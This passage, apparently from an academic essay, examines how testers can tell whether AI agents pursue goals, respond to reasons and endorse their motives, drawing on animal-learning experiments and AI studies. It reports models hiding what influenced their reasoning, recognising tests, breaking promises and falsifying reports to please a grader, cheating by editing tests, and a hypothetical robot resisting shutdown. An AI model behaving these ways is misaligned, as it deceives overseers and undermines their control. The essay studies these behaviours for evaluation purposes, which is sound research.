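The receptivity score relies on what the agent writes, and many models now write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before answering. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues planted hints to the answers in multiple-choice questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Their unfaithful passages, which left out the hint, tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

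Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints, including a user's suggested answer. In 41,832 runs, the hints changed the models' answers 10,276 times. The rate at which models acknowledged this influence ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. A tester who reads only the agent's explanation to the customer could therefore miss many of the considerations that appear in its chain of thought.

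Such rates depend partly on who does the scoring. When Young applied three scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A receptivity score of 0.90 from one judge might be 0.80 from another, so the tester should have a second judge score at least a sample of the notes.

What a model says about its reasons also depends on where it gets its information. Gema and colleagues put the same hints about a user's preferences either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's emails. All 15 models were less likely to state that they were tailoring an answer when the hint came from a tool. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. This is a problem for tests of booking agents, because these agents learn about fares and charges mostly through tools.

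Models also mention considerations that have little effect on their decisions. In Tafveez's experiment, 92% to 100% of the explanations for inspecting used expected-value reasoning. When Tafveez raised the probability of a problem, Sonnet mentioned the increase in at least 92% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of the selected cases. When the description of the evidence changed, the models mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of their explanations, although it often reversed their decisions. A tester who relied on these explanations would have overestimated how much the probability influenced the models and underestimated the influence of how the evidence was described.

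*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' reasoning can be unfaithful even without planted hints. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave nearly the same step-by-step reasoning when they reached opposite answers to the same question, although GPT-4o's reasoning did change with its answer.

Researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning affects its actions by editing that reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) did this with driving models that write a passage of reasoning before they plan a path. It compared edits that changed the meaning with paraphrases, meaningless filler and deletion. For two of the models, AutoVLA and NORION, the presence of some text mattered more than what the text said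 about the road. A tester could change "€129 with baggage" to "€89 with baggage" in the booking agent's notes and see whether the purchase changes. If the purchase changes only when the notes are deleted, the comparison in them probably does not lead to the purchase.

None of this undermines the reactivity score, because that score counts purchases. An agent that reliably switches tickets when the total price changes is responding to the price, even if it explains its choice badly. But it makes the gap between receptivity and reactivity harder to interpret. When the agent mentions a charge and buys the ticket anyway, it may have recognised a reason and failed to act on it, or it may have repeated a phrase from the page that played no part in its decision. Asking a copy of the agent which ticket is cheapest in total would help distinguish these cases.

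### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. Gema and colleagues had a judge look through the models' reasoning for signs that they recognised the test. The share of runs with such signs stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of the 15 models, but when the user's message stated the preference directly, it reached 12.6% for Inkling and 14.1% for Kimi K2.6. The signs were less common when the hint came from a tool. The researchers left the flagged runs out of most of their analyses, which barely changed the gap between hints from users and hints from tools.

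These rates are probably too low, because a judge can count only the suspicions a model writes down, and models often leave out things that affect their answers. The rates also come from single answers to questions of opinion. A booking agent that spends an hour on a simulated travel site has many more chances to notice something odd, such as a payment page that accepts any card number.

An agent may notice a test without behaving differently, so the tester should compare runs in which the agent remarks on the test with runs in which it doesn't. If the agent avoids extra charges equally often in both, she has less reason to worry that awareness of the test affects the result. She can also add "it does what the tester seems to want" to her list of rival goal hypotheses. To distinguish this from a goal of finding low prices, she needs a page on which the two hypotheses predict different choices.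 For example, a stray comment in the page's code might suggest that the tester expects the agent to choose the €129 ticket, although an equivalent one costs €99.

### Training on cases like those in the test

Training can raise a model's score on one kind of case but barely improve its behaviour on others. Karvonen and colleagues cite a method for training models to explain their own behaviour. It produced a gain of 35 percentage points in tests with planted hints, but only 2 on more general benchmark questions.

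A developer could also produce a high reactivity score by training the booking agent on hundreds of pages with baggage charges, without making it any better at comparing total prices. The tester should therefore find out which kinds of charges were in the training data and include others in the test. If the agent has learned why a baggage charge matters, it should also avoid a cheap fare to a distant airport that requires a €60 taxi ride.

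## Finding out which outcomes an action is meant to bring about

A booking agent could respond to reasons as expected and still have a goal the tester hasn't thought of. Suppose it switches tickets whenever a baggage charge makes the usual one more expensive. It may be trying to save the user money. If an automated reviewer at the travel company marks down expensive bookings, it may instead be trying to get a good mark, with low fares only as the means. Both hypotheses predict the same purchases as long as low fares earn good marks. To tell them apart, the tester has to change the outcomes themselves, by making one worthless, breaking its link with the action, or guaranteeing it in advance, and see whether the agent still does the same thing.

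### Outcome devaluation and contingency degradation

Psychologists have the same difficulty with rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing produces it, or because seeing the lever has come to trigger the movement. *GOALIATH* describes two criteria that Heyes and Dickinson proposed for calling such behaviour goal-directed. The animal must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion).

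Outcome devaluation tests whether an action depends on a desire for its outcome. In a typical experiment described in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, a rat learns to press a lever for one food, such as pellets, and to pull a chain for another, such as a sucrose solution. The experimenters then let it have as much as it wants of one food. If the rat was pressing the lever to get pellets, then after filling up on pellets it should press less but keep pulling the chain. Experimenters usually deliver neither food during this test, because otherwise the rat could learn during the test that pressing has become less rewarding.

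Contingency degradation tests for the belief. The pellets stay desirable, but the experimenters also deliver them when the rat hasn't pressed. Psychologists measure the link between an action A and an outcome O as

ΔP = P(O|A) − P(O|¬A)

which is the probability of the outcome after the action minus its probability without the action. If half of the rat's presses produce a pellet and pellets never arrive otherwise, ΔP is 0.5. If pellets become just as likely when the rat does nothing, ΔP falls to zero, and a rat that pressed in order to get pellets has no reason to continue.

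According to *Predictive representations* (2024), rats tend to press a lever less for a devalued food after moderate training but keep pressing after extensive training. An action can therefore start out goal-directed and become a habit. The same could happen to a booking agent's purchases if developers train it on thousands of similar pages.

These experiments come close to Fischer and Ravizza's condition. The experimenters leave the rat's learned way of acting alone, take away its reason to press, and check whether it stops. But this test requires more reactivity than Fischer and Ravizza do, since the rat has to change its behaviour in the situation tested and not just in some possible one. The experiments also don't test whether the rat recognises the reason. People can recognise a reason without acting on it, as *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive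 Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* found, much as an AI agent can score well on receptivity and badly on reactivity.

*Hierarchical Action Control* calls an action goal-directed if it is sensitive both to the value of its consequences and to its causal link with them, but warns that showing an action is a habit isn't straightforward. A rat that keeps pressing the lever after being fed pellets is harder to interpret than one that stops, because it may be acting from habit or may not have eaten enough to lose its appetite. Experimenters can check its appetite by offering it more pellets.

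The tester needs a similar check. Suppose she tells the booking agent that the user's employer will pay any fare and that the user would prefer a later flight, but the agent still buys the cheapest ticket. It may be acting out of habit, or it may want low fares whatever the user cares about. She could offer it the same tickets in an unfamiliar format, such as a sentence in an email, where a habit of clicking wouldn't help it choose. If it still picks the cheapest one, it probably values low fares as much as it did before her message.

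### How the two kinds of control map onto reinforcement learning

Researchers often model goal-directed control as model-based reinforcement learning, in which the system plans with a model of its environment, and habitual control as model-free learning, in which it only stores how well actions have turned out. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes this mapping and notes that either kind of control, or both, may produce the same action, so the source is difficult to infer from behaviour alone.

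Q-learning is model-free. In the earlier example, the booking agent valued buying the top ticket at 10 and sorting the list at 9, because sorting led to the purchase. Suppose the purchase stops earning points. If the algorithm has stopped learning, neither estimate changes, and the agent keeps sorting and buying. If it is still learning, the next purchase lowers the estimate for buying to 0, but the estimate for sorting stays at 9 until the agent sorts the list again, when the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 9 = −9. A model-based agent that learned of the change could replace the 10 with 0, recalculate the value of sorting, and stop before making another purchase.

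Devaluation alone can't establish that a system plans, however. A system can also store a successor representation, a table of which states it can expect to visit later, and keep the rewards separately. The value of a state s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to state s′, with later visits counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there. A booking agent with such a table could set the reward for a cheap ticket to zero and stop sorting at once. But if the site changed its "sort" button to order flights by duration, M would be out of date, and the agent would keep sorting until it had relearned where sorting led. *Predictive representations* points out that the early devaluation experiments effectively changed only rewards, so a successor representation could explain their results as well as planning could. A tester should therefore change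 the route to the outcome as well as its value.

### Tests on language agents

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, ran something close to a devaluation test in a simulated household, science laboratory and online shop. They stopped agents partway through tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx", leaving the earlier actions and the current observation unchanged. The agents could then act or ask what the task was. GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of responses in the household, 36.7% in the laboratory and 94.6% in the shop.

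The models were generally more likely to act when the context suggested a next step. In the household, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, but in only 28.9% when a choice remained open. In the shop, a page with every option already selected suggests a purchase, even though the model has no information about whether the customer wants that product.

A missing task doesn't make the outcome worthless, and a model might reasonably guess the task from what it has already done. Liu and colleagues' other test is more informative. They replaced the task with one that made the original next action wrong, such as asking for a red product when the original action would select a blue one. As they fine-tuned models on recorded tasks, the models in most settings became more likely to repeat the original action. One model correctly restated that it should put two cellphones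 in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer.

This looks much like the habit of a heavily trained rat, and the cellphone case also shows recognition without reaction. Liu and colleagues reduced the problem by penalizing models during training for becoming less sensitive to changes in the task. The penalty raised Qwen3-8B's average success in unfamiliar settings from 42.5% to 47.6%.

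A language agent can also pursue a goal and have a habit that interferes with it, so calling it only "goal-directed" or only "habitual" would be incomplete. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent moving around a grid always succeeded when it had to fetch a key to unlock the door to its goal. But it took noticeably different routes when the grid contained a key that served no purpose, possibly because the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

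*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) considers two ways to devalue an outcome for an AI agent: setting its reward to zero without telling the agent, or telling the agent about the change. An agent that isn't told has to learn from its own results, which a system with habits can also do, given time. Telling the agent lets it stop at once, but a language model that does so may be reproducing the response suggested by the many accounts of human behavior it has read. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none ruled out this explanation.

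That is a serious problem for a psychiatrist who wants to know whether a machine shares a process with human patients, but it matters less to someone testing for goals. If the booking agent stops buying cheap tickets when they lose their value, its purchases depend on that value, even if it learned from text that people behave this way.

### Can a habit be intentional?

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that an agent without a model of its environment can still act with intent. It compares the agent's stored responses to the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1. People sometimes act intentionally without deliberating, and some philosophers count habitual actions as intentional. The paper also cites the legal scholar Antony Duff's definition of intention, which doesn't mention planning. Under this definition,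 someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if she wants the result, believes that her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief.

One practical argument for ascribing intent to algorithms is that some laws against fraud and unfair competition define an offence partly by its intent. If we refuse to ascribe intent to algorithms, those laws could become unenforceable against them.

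Ashton and Franklin are right that planning at the moment of action isn't necessary. But Duff's definition requires a belief about a particular result, and a stored value of 9 for sorting doesn't specify any result. Human habits, by contrast, often still depend on a result. Someone who takes her usual road to work without thinking will normally take another if she hears that her office has moved. A frozen table of action values can't adjust in this way.

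Training reinforced sorting because sorting led to a rewarded purchase, so one could instead look for the intent in the training process. The intent would then belong to a larger system that includes the training, and not to the agent that buys the tickets.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

The same question about training arises for *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock just big enough to block a pipe wouldn't change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent, however well it blocks the water.

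Their simplest example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is 0.30. If the experimenters change the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should start going left. It should also reverse its choice if the ice becomes so slippery that it usually ends up on the opposite side.

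To separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means, the experimenters could also make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. A tester could examine the booking agent the same way by making the reviewer's marks independent of price. If the agent stops seeking low fares once it learns this, it was seeking them for the marks.

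Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure can recover which parts of a system make decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenters can make all the necessary interventions. Real booking agents may misread a page or overlook a notice, so an agent that fails to adapt may still have a goal.

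Fischer and Ravizza also consider what would happen if the reasons were different, but they hold fixed the mechanism that produced the action. Kenton and colleagues let the policy change and sometimes count the process that created it as part of the agent. On their account, a thermostat isn't an agent by itself, because it would keep behaving the same way if the heater started to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers is an agent, because the designers would have built it differently. Similarly, a reinforcement learner's training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't.

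Kenton and colleagues regard this as an important insight about where simple agents get their goal-directedness. It helps explain why the top-row habit works so well on ordinary pages. But a customer who buys a ticket through the frozen agent can't rely on the developers to retrain it first. To predict that purchase, the tester has to find out whether the agent adapts without retraining, for instance when the page has a notice that the "sort" button now orders flights by duration.

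### When is an outcome intended?

An agent usually causes many outcomes that it isn't trying to bring about. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues propose a way to separate these from the outcomes it intends. As a first approximation, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

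In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, Bob would still want to start the fire, because he would still want the money. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start it. So he intended to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

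This simple version has trouble with actions that have several purposes. Suppose a booking agent wants a ticket that is both cheap and direct, and the only alternative is neither. Making the alternative cheap might not be enough to make it just as good, and nor might making it direct, although doing both would be. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes, and also the settings in which they occur. An agent that took action a intended to cause outcomes o in setting e if:

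1. There is a set of outcomes y that includes o, and a set of settings w that includes e, in which a causes y.
2. If some other action, a′, were certain to bring about y in w too, it would serve the agent just as well as a.
3. No smaller set of outcomes or settings would be enough to make a′ just as good.

The third condition excludes side effects. If the cheap, direct flight also comes with a free magazine that the agent doesn't care about, the alternative can be made just as good without adding the magazine.

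The mathematical version compares policies instead of single actions. If the agent follows policy π, the second condition requires an alternative policy π̂ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with y guaranteed in w]

where E[U] is expected utility, the average value of the results to the agent.

Ward and colleagues apply this to a recommender system that gets one point whenever the user watches something. At any given time, the user is in the mood for either comedy or drama. She watches anything that matches her mood, and she watches addictive content whatever her mood. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, and the system then gets its point regardless of what it shows.

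Suppose she is equally likely to want comedy, want drama or be asleep. Always showing addictive content then earns 1 point on average. Always showing the genre she doesn't want earns only 1/3, because it works only when she is asleep. If someone guaranteed that she would watch whenever she was awake, showing the unwanted genre would also earn 1 point. The system therefore intends to make her watch when she is awake, but not when she is asleep, because no guarantee is needed then.

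A recommender that always matched a user's mood would also intend to make the user watch. The definition identifies what a system is trying to achieve, but people have to decide whether its means are acceptable. A system can intend its means too. A robot that fetches coffee may intend to get beans, use the espresso machine and resist being switched off, because it could skip any of these steps if someone guaranteed that step's result.

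Guaranteeing an outcome is an extreme form of contingency degradation. If a travel site refunds the difference between any ticket and the cheapest one on the page, the user pays the lowest price whichever ticket the booking agent chooses. P(O|A) and P(O|¬A) are both 1, so ΔP is zero. A rat normally has to learn from experience that the contingency has changed, but a tester can tell the agent about the refund before it chooses.

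### Inferring intention from behaviour

The definition depends on the agent's beliefs and values. In a well-known philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle.

Testers can't easily read a language model's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version. Guarantee an outcome, and if the agent changes its policy, count that outcome as intended, again using the smallest sets of outcomes and settings that produce a change. They prove that this gives the same verdict as the original definition under two conditions:

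- **The agent is robustly optimal.** It maximises its expected utility after every intervention.
- **The agent departs from the alternative policy only for a gain.** It chooses its usual policy only if that policy brings strictly more utility.

Without the first condition, an agent that changed its behaviour because of irrelevant wording could seem to have all sorts of intentions. The second condition prevents mistakes when two options are equally good. If the site refunds any price difference, a price-seeking agent might still sort the list, because sorting does no harm. The tester would then wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't been sorting to get a low price. She could prevent this by having the site charge €1 for sorting. Without the refund, the agent might pay €1 to save €30, but with the refund, sorting would only waste €1.

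Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural test to agents in CoinRun, a video game in which a character has to get past obstacles to collect a coin. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. By Ward and colleagues' test, it hadn't intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change its route, so by the same test it had.

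Ward and colleagues didn't check every set of outcomes that included the coin, so the test shows only that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to go right. Still, the agent's behaviour resembles the top-row habit, because going right had always led it to the coin during training.

They also tried the test on GPT-4, then a leading language model. They told it to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user mentioned a banana unprompted, GPT-4 just agreed it was a good choice. When the user mentioned an apple, it kept hinting. This fits an intention to make the user say "banana" rather than just any fruit. In another exchange, GPT-4 told someone who might be having a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was on the way, it advised him to chew an aspirin if he wasn't allergic, which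 suggests that its first reply was meant to get him medical help.

In a third case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text in order to teach him how to make explosives, because it refused once he said he already knew how.

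Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have identified the text as instructions for making C-4 until the user named the explosive, much as Louis didn't recognise his uncle. Or it may have identified them from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once the user mentioned C-4. A control variant could have the user name C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the user's claimed knowledge would probably not be what changed its response.

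The translation case also shows how the behavioural test differs from Fischer and Ravizza's condition. Both involve removing a reason for an action and checking for a change, but Fischer and Ravizza require the agent to do otherwise for the reason in question. The behavioural test counts any change in policy unless its two conditions hold. In the translation case, GPT-4 changed its response, but probably not because the user already had the knowledge.

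### Changing what a model believes its grader wants

A language model may write good code because users want it, or because the model expects a grader, the automated process that scores its output, to reward good code. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for the second possibility by changing what models believed about their graders, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) and the longer paper *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

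The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They didn't only state the preference in the prompt, because a model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what the grader rewarded but didn't show AI models acting on it, so the models couldn't just copy the behaviour.

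Changing one belief was not enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, the model may have inferred that users like it too. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader wanted style f and the users, or another party such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite style. They trained a second copy to believe the reverse. Their measure was

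grader gap = rate of f when the grader wants f − rate of f when the other party wants f

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the other party.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

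The researchers also tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, but only 9% of the time when it believed the reverse. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

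Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose tendencies they already had some evidence about. Two of these, trained by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. The average grader gap for one coding style was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that cheated, while for Kimi K2.5 it rose from 2 to 15. The researchers also trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, one each to please users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of the four evaluations the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They think this version had learned its preference poorly, which is plausible but makes a small gap hard to interpret.

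This method changes what the model believes will achieve the supposed goal without changing the goal itself, unlike outcome devaluation. It is therefore closer to Kenton and colleagues' test. It also resembles Fischer and Ravizza's, since the grader's preference gives a reward-seeking model a sufficient reason to act differently. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so on a strict view the researchers tested new models. Comparing two similarly trained copies helps, because general effects of fine-tuning should influence both. The conclusion about the original model still assumes that the documents changed its beliefs but not its goals.

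A large grader gap also doesn't show whether the model wants good scores for their own sake or only because bad scores would lead the developers to modify it. Kenton and colleagues' method suggests a further experiment in which researchers make the model believe that scores no longer affect its training or use. A model that wanted high scores only to avoid modification should then stop trying to please the grader, while one that wanted them for their own sake should continue.

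## Testing whether a system endorses its own motives

People sometimes pursue a goal they wish they didn't have. A smoker may hate her craving and still be good at finding a shop that sells cigarettes at midnight. If the price doubled or the shop closed, she would adapt just as a contented smoker would, so tests that vary the outcome or the route to it don't distinguish the two smokers. Frankfurt thought the difference between them was central to being a person.

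### Frankfurt's hierarchy of desires

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt sorts desires by what they are about. A first-order desire is a desire to do something or bring something about, such as to smoke. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

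A second-order desire need not be a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but doesn't want the craving to move him to take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants to take the drug and also wants to abstain. He would rather act on the desire to abstain, but the craving moves him anyway. The willing addict is glad to act on his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it, but Frankfurt thinks he may still be responsible for taking the drug. The third addict is a wanton, a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it, though he too may feel torn between taking the drug and abstaining.

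Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons. A wanton can still reason carefully about how to get what it wants, so a system that fails a test of endorsement may be highly goal-directed. *Frankfurt's Theory* extends the idea to single actions: even a person acts wantonly when no second-order volition supports the desire that moves her. A tester should therefore ask about one preference at a time.

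It isn't obvious why a second-order volition should settle which motives a person endorses, since it is only another desire. She could be as indifferent to her second-order desires as the wanton is to his first-order ones. If a third-order desire is needed to settle whether she endorses the second-order one, a fourth may be needed for the third, and so on.

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson raised this objection and proposed that a person's standpoint consists of her values, not her higher-order desires. A squash player who is losing badly may feel an urge to hit his opponent in the face with his racket, though he sees nothing worthwhile in doing so. If he acted on the urge, he would act against his values. Values concern what is worth doing rather than which desires to have, so Watson doesn't need a hierarchy of desires. But he later conceded that people can wholeheartedly do things they don't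 think best.

Frankfurt's first answer was that someone who identifies decisively with a desire settles the question at every higher level. He defended this in *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987) by comparing it to checking a sum. We could check a sum forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once we are confident that another check would give the same result. Similarly, a person can stop asking whether she stands behind a desire once she has no conflict left and expects further reflection to change nothing.

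*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) credits Michael Bratman with developing both Frankfurt's and Watson's ideas. For Bratman, an agent takes a stand on its desires through policies about which ones to treat as reasons, such as a policy of giving a craving no weight when making plans. Bratman's version is the easiest to test on a language model, because a tester can let the model write or choose such a policy and then put it in the system prompt.

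### A test in four steps

Imagine a travel site that reveals each fare only after a click. It lists 40 flights, but the booking agent usually opens ten and buys the cheapest of those. A tester wants to know whether the agent endorses this preference for short searches. She could proceed in four steps:

1. **Establish the preference.** She makes short searches costly, for instance by showing the agent that they usually lead to a more expensive ticket, and checks that it still prefers them.
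2. **Ask about it.** She describes the preference and asks whether the agent wants it to guide its searches.
3. **Offer a standing instruction.** The agent chooses an instruction for its future sessions. One option tells it to stop when it has seen enough, another tells it to open every fare, and a third has nothing to do with searching.
4. **Observe later sessions.** She installs the chosen instruction and counts the fares the agent opens.

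An agent like the willing addict would choose the instruction to stop early. An agent like the unwilling addict would choose the instruction to open every fare, but might still stop after ten. A wanton would have no stable preference between the instructions.

An agent's choice of instruction is better evidence than its answer to a question, because models often explain their behaviour inaccurately. According to *AI Wellbeing*, Stalnaker's view that desires are dispositions to act is so popular that one of its opponents calls it the "standard theory". On that view, a second-order volition would be a disposition to make a particular first-order desire effective, and choosing an instruction is a way of doing that. But the agent has to know what the instructions do, so the tester should first show it examples of searches under each one.

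She should also ask some copies of the agent the question and have other copies choose the instruction, because a copy that has just said it wants to be thorough may choose the thorough instruction only to be consistent. She should then assign the same instructions to further copies at random, since an agent may follow any instruction, whoever chose it. If those copies follow the instructions equally well, the later searches show only that the instructions work, and any evidence of endorsement has to come from the choice.

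### Preferences revealed by costly choices

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) looked for stable preferences in 20 models from ten providers. They had each model choose between two tasks and then do the one it chose, because a model's stated preference may be for a task it would avoid if it had to do it.

In one experiment, each model made 900 choices between a shorter version of a task and a longer one with twice as many items. Three kinds of task were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and three were creative, such as inventing metaphors. At the same output length, most models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models, although among the nine that answered without reasoning first, the trend could have been due to chance.

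In another experiment, each model was given 900 pairs of questions and answered the one it preferred from each pair. Wang and colleagues wrote some of the questions to elicit the mostly contemplative text that models produce when they can write about anything. Nearly every model liked these questions best. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories was typically large enough for it to choose the favourite about 97% of the time. All 20 models also tended to avoid questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

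More capable models were less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. However, some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. Without these models, the trend was weaker for questions and no longer distinguishable from chance for work tasks. Someone testing the booking agent should therefore vary the order of the options, because a preference for one position may otherwise look like a preference about searches.

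These choices had consequences, but the models gave up little by following their preferences. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) attached a cost in coins to following such preferences. They asked three Claude models what they would like to talk about, then let each model explore a virtual environment with four rooms of letters. One room's letters matched the model's stated interests, and the other three rooms held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Each model had ten sessions of free exploration, ten in which rooms charged coins for entry, and ten in which rooms paid coins. When rooms charged, the room of interests cost 20 coins and the room of criticism cost 2. When rooms paid, the room of interests paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20.

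The average numbers of letters read per session were:

| Model | Letters | Free exploration | Rooms cost coins | Rooms paid coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Interests | 4.6 | 6.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Criticism | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Interests | 9.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Criticism | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.6 |

Opus 4 kept its preference under both incentives, while Sonnet 4 did not when reading criticism earned a larger reward. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed no clear preference during free exploration and read mostly criticism when doing so earned a reward.

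The prices were a weaker test than they appear. Each model received 200 coins before the rooms began to charge. Even if Opus 4 had paid the entrance fee again for every letter it read, its average session would have cost about 194 coins, so it rarely had to give anything up. Tagliabue and Dung also acknowledge that they never told the models what the coins were for or gave them a reason to save any. A better test for the booking agent would make it give up something it demonstrably pursues, such as a cheap ticket.

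Preferences between outcomes may not motivate models at all. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to use such preferences as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives. They then told each model that an outcome it had ranked high or low would come about if its work won a competition. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese texts. Three AI judges compared their work.

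No model did reliably better work on any task for an outcome it preferred. The models could have done better, since telling them to try harder improved their work on all four tasks. They also did worse overall when the promised outcome was harmful, such as research on bioweapons, so they hadn't ignored the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that we should assume by default that models lack desires of this kind. Their result is good evidence that a model can rank outcomes without being motivated by them, but it doesn't count against preferences that show up directly in what a model does. The booking agent's preference for short searches is one of these, since the tester can count the fares it opens.

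### Choosing and following instructions

Francis Rhys Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) proposed that a person needs agency, an ability to ascribe mental states to others, and self-awareness. Citing Frankfurt's second-order volitions, Ward defined self-awareness to include the capacity to evaluate one's own values and change oneself as a result. Ward knew of no work that evaluated AI systems for this capacity. Researchers have since studied several parts of it.

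In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models tools for rewriting their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then either adopted the draft or signaled that the model was finished. Some of the 54 runs assigned the model a goal, either to improve itself or to make itself happier, and the rest assigned none.

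The two Claude models declared themselves finished in all 18 of their runs, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs. In a run that Stroganov extended, it was still rewriting its prompt after 101 versions. It described one new version as a great advance in empathy and ethics, but the changes were mostly new adjectives and headings.

Stroganov also checked whether changes made during the improvement runs affected the models' answers. Each model answered a question under its old prompt and its new one, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was reversed. GPT-4o could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred the new prompt's answer in seven of ten comparisons and the old prompt's answer in one.

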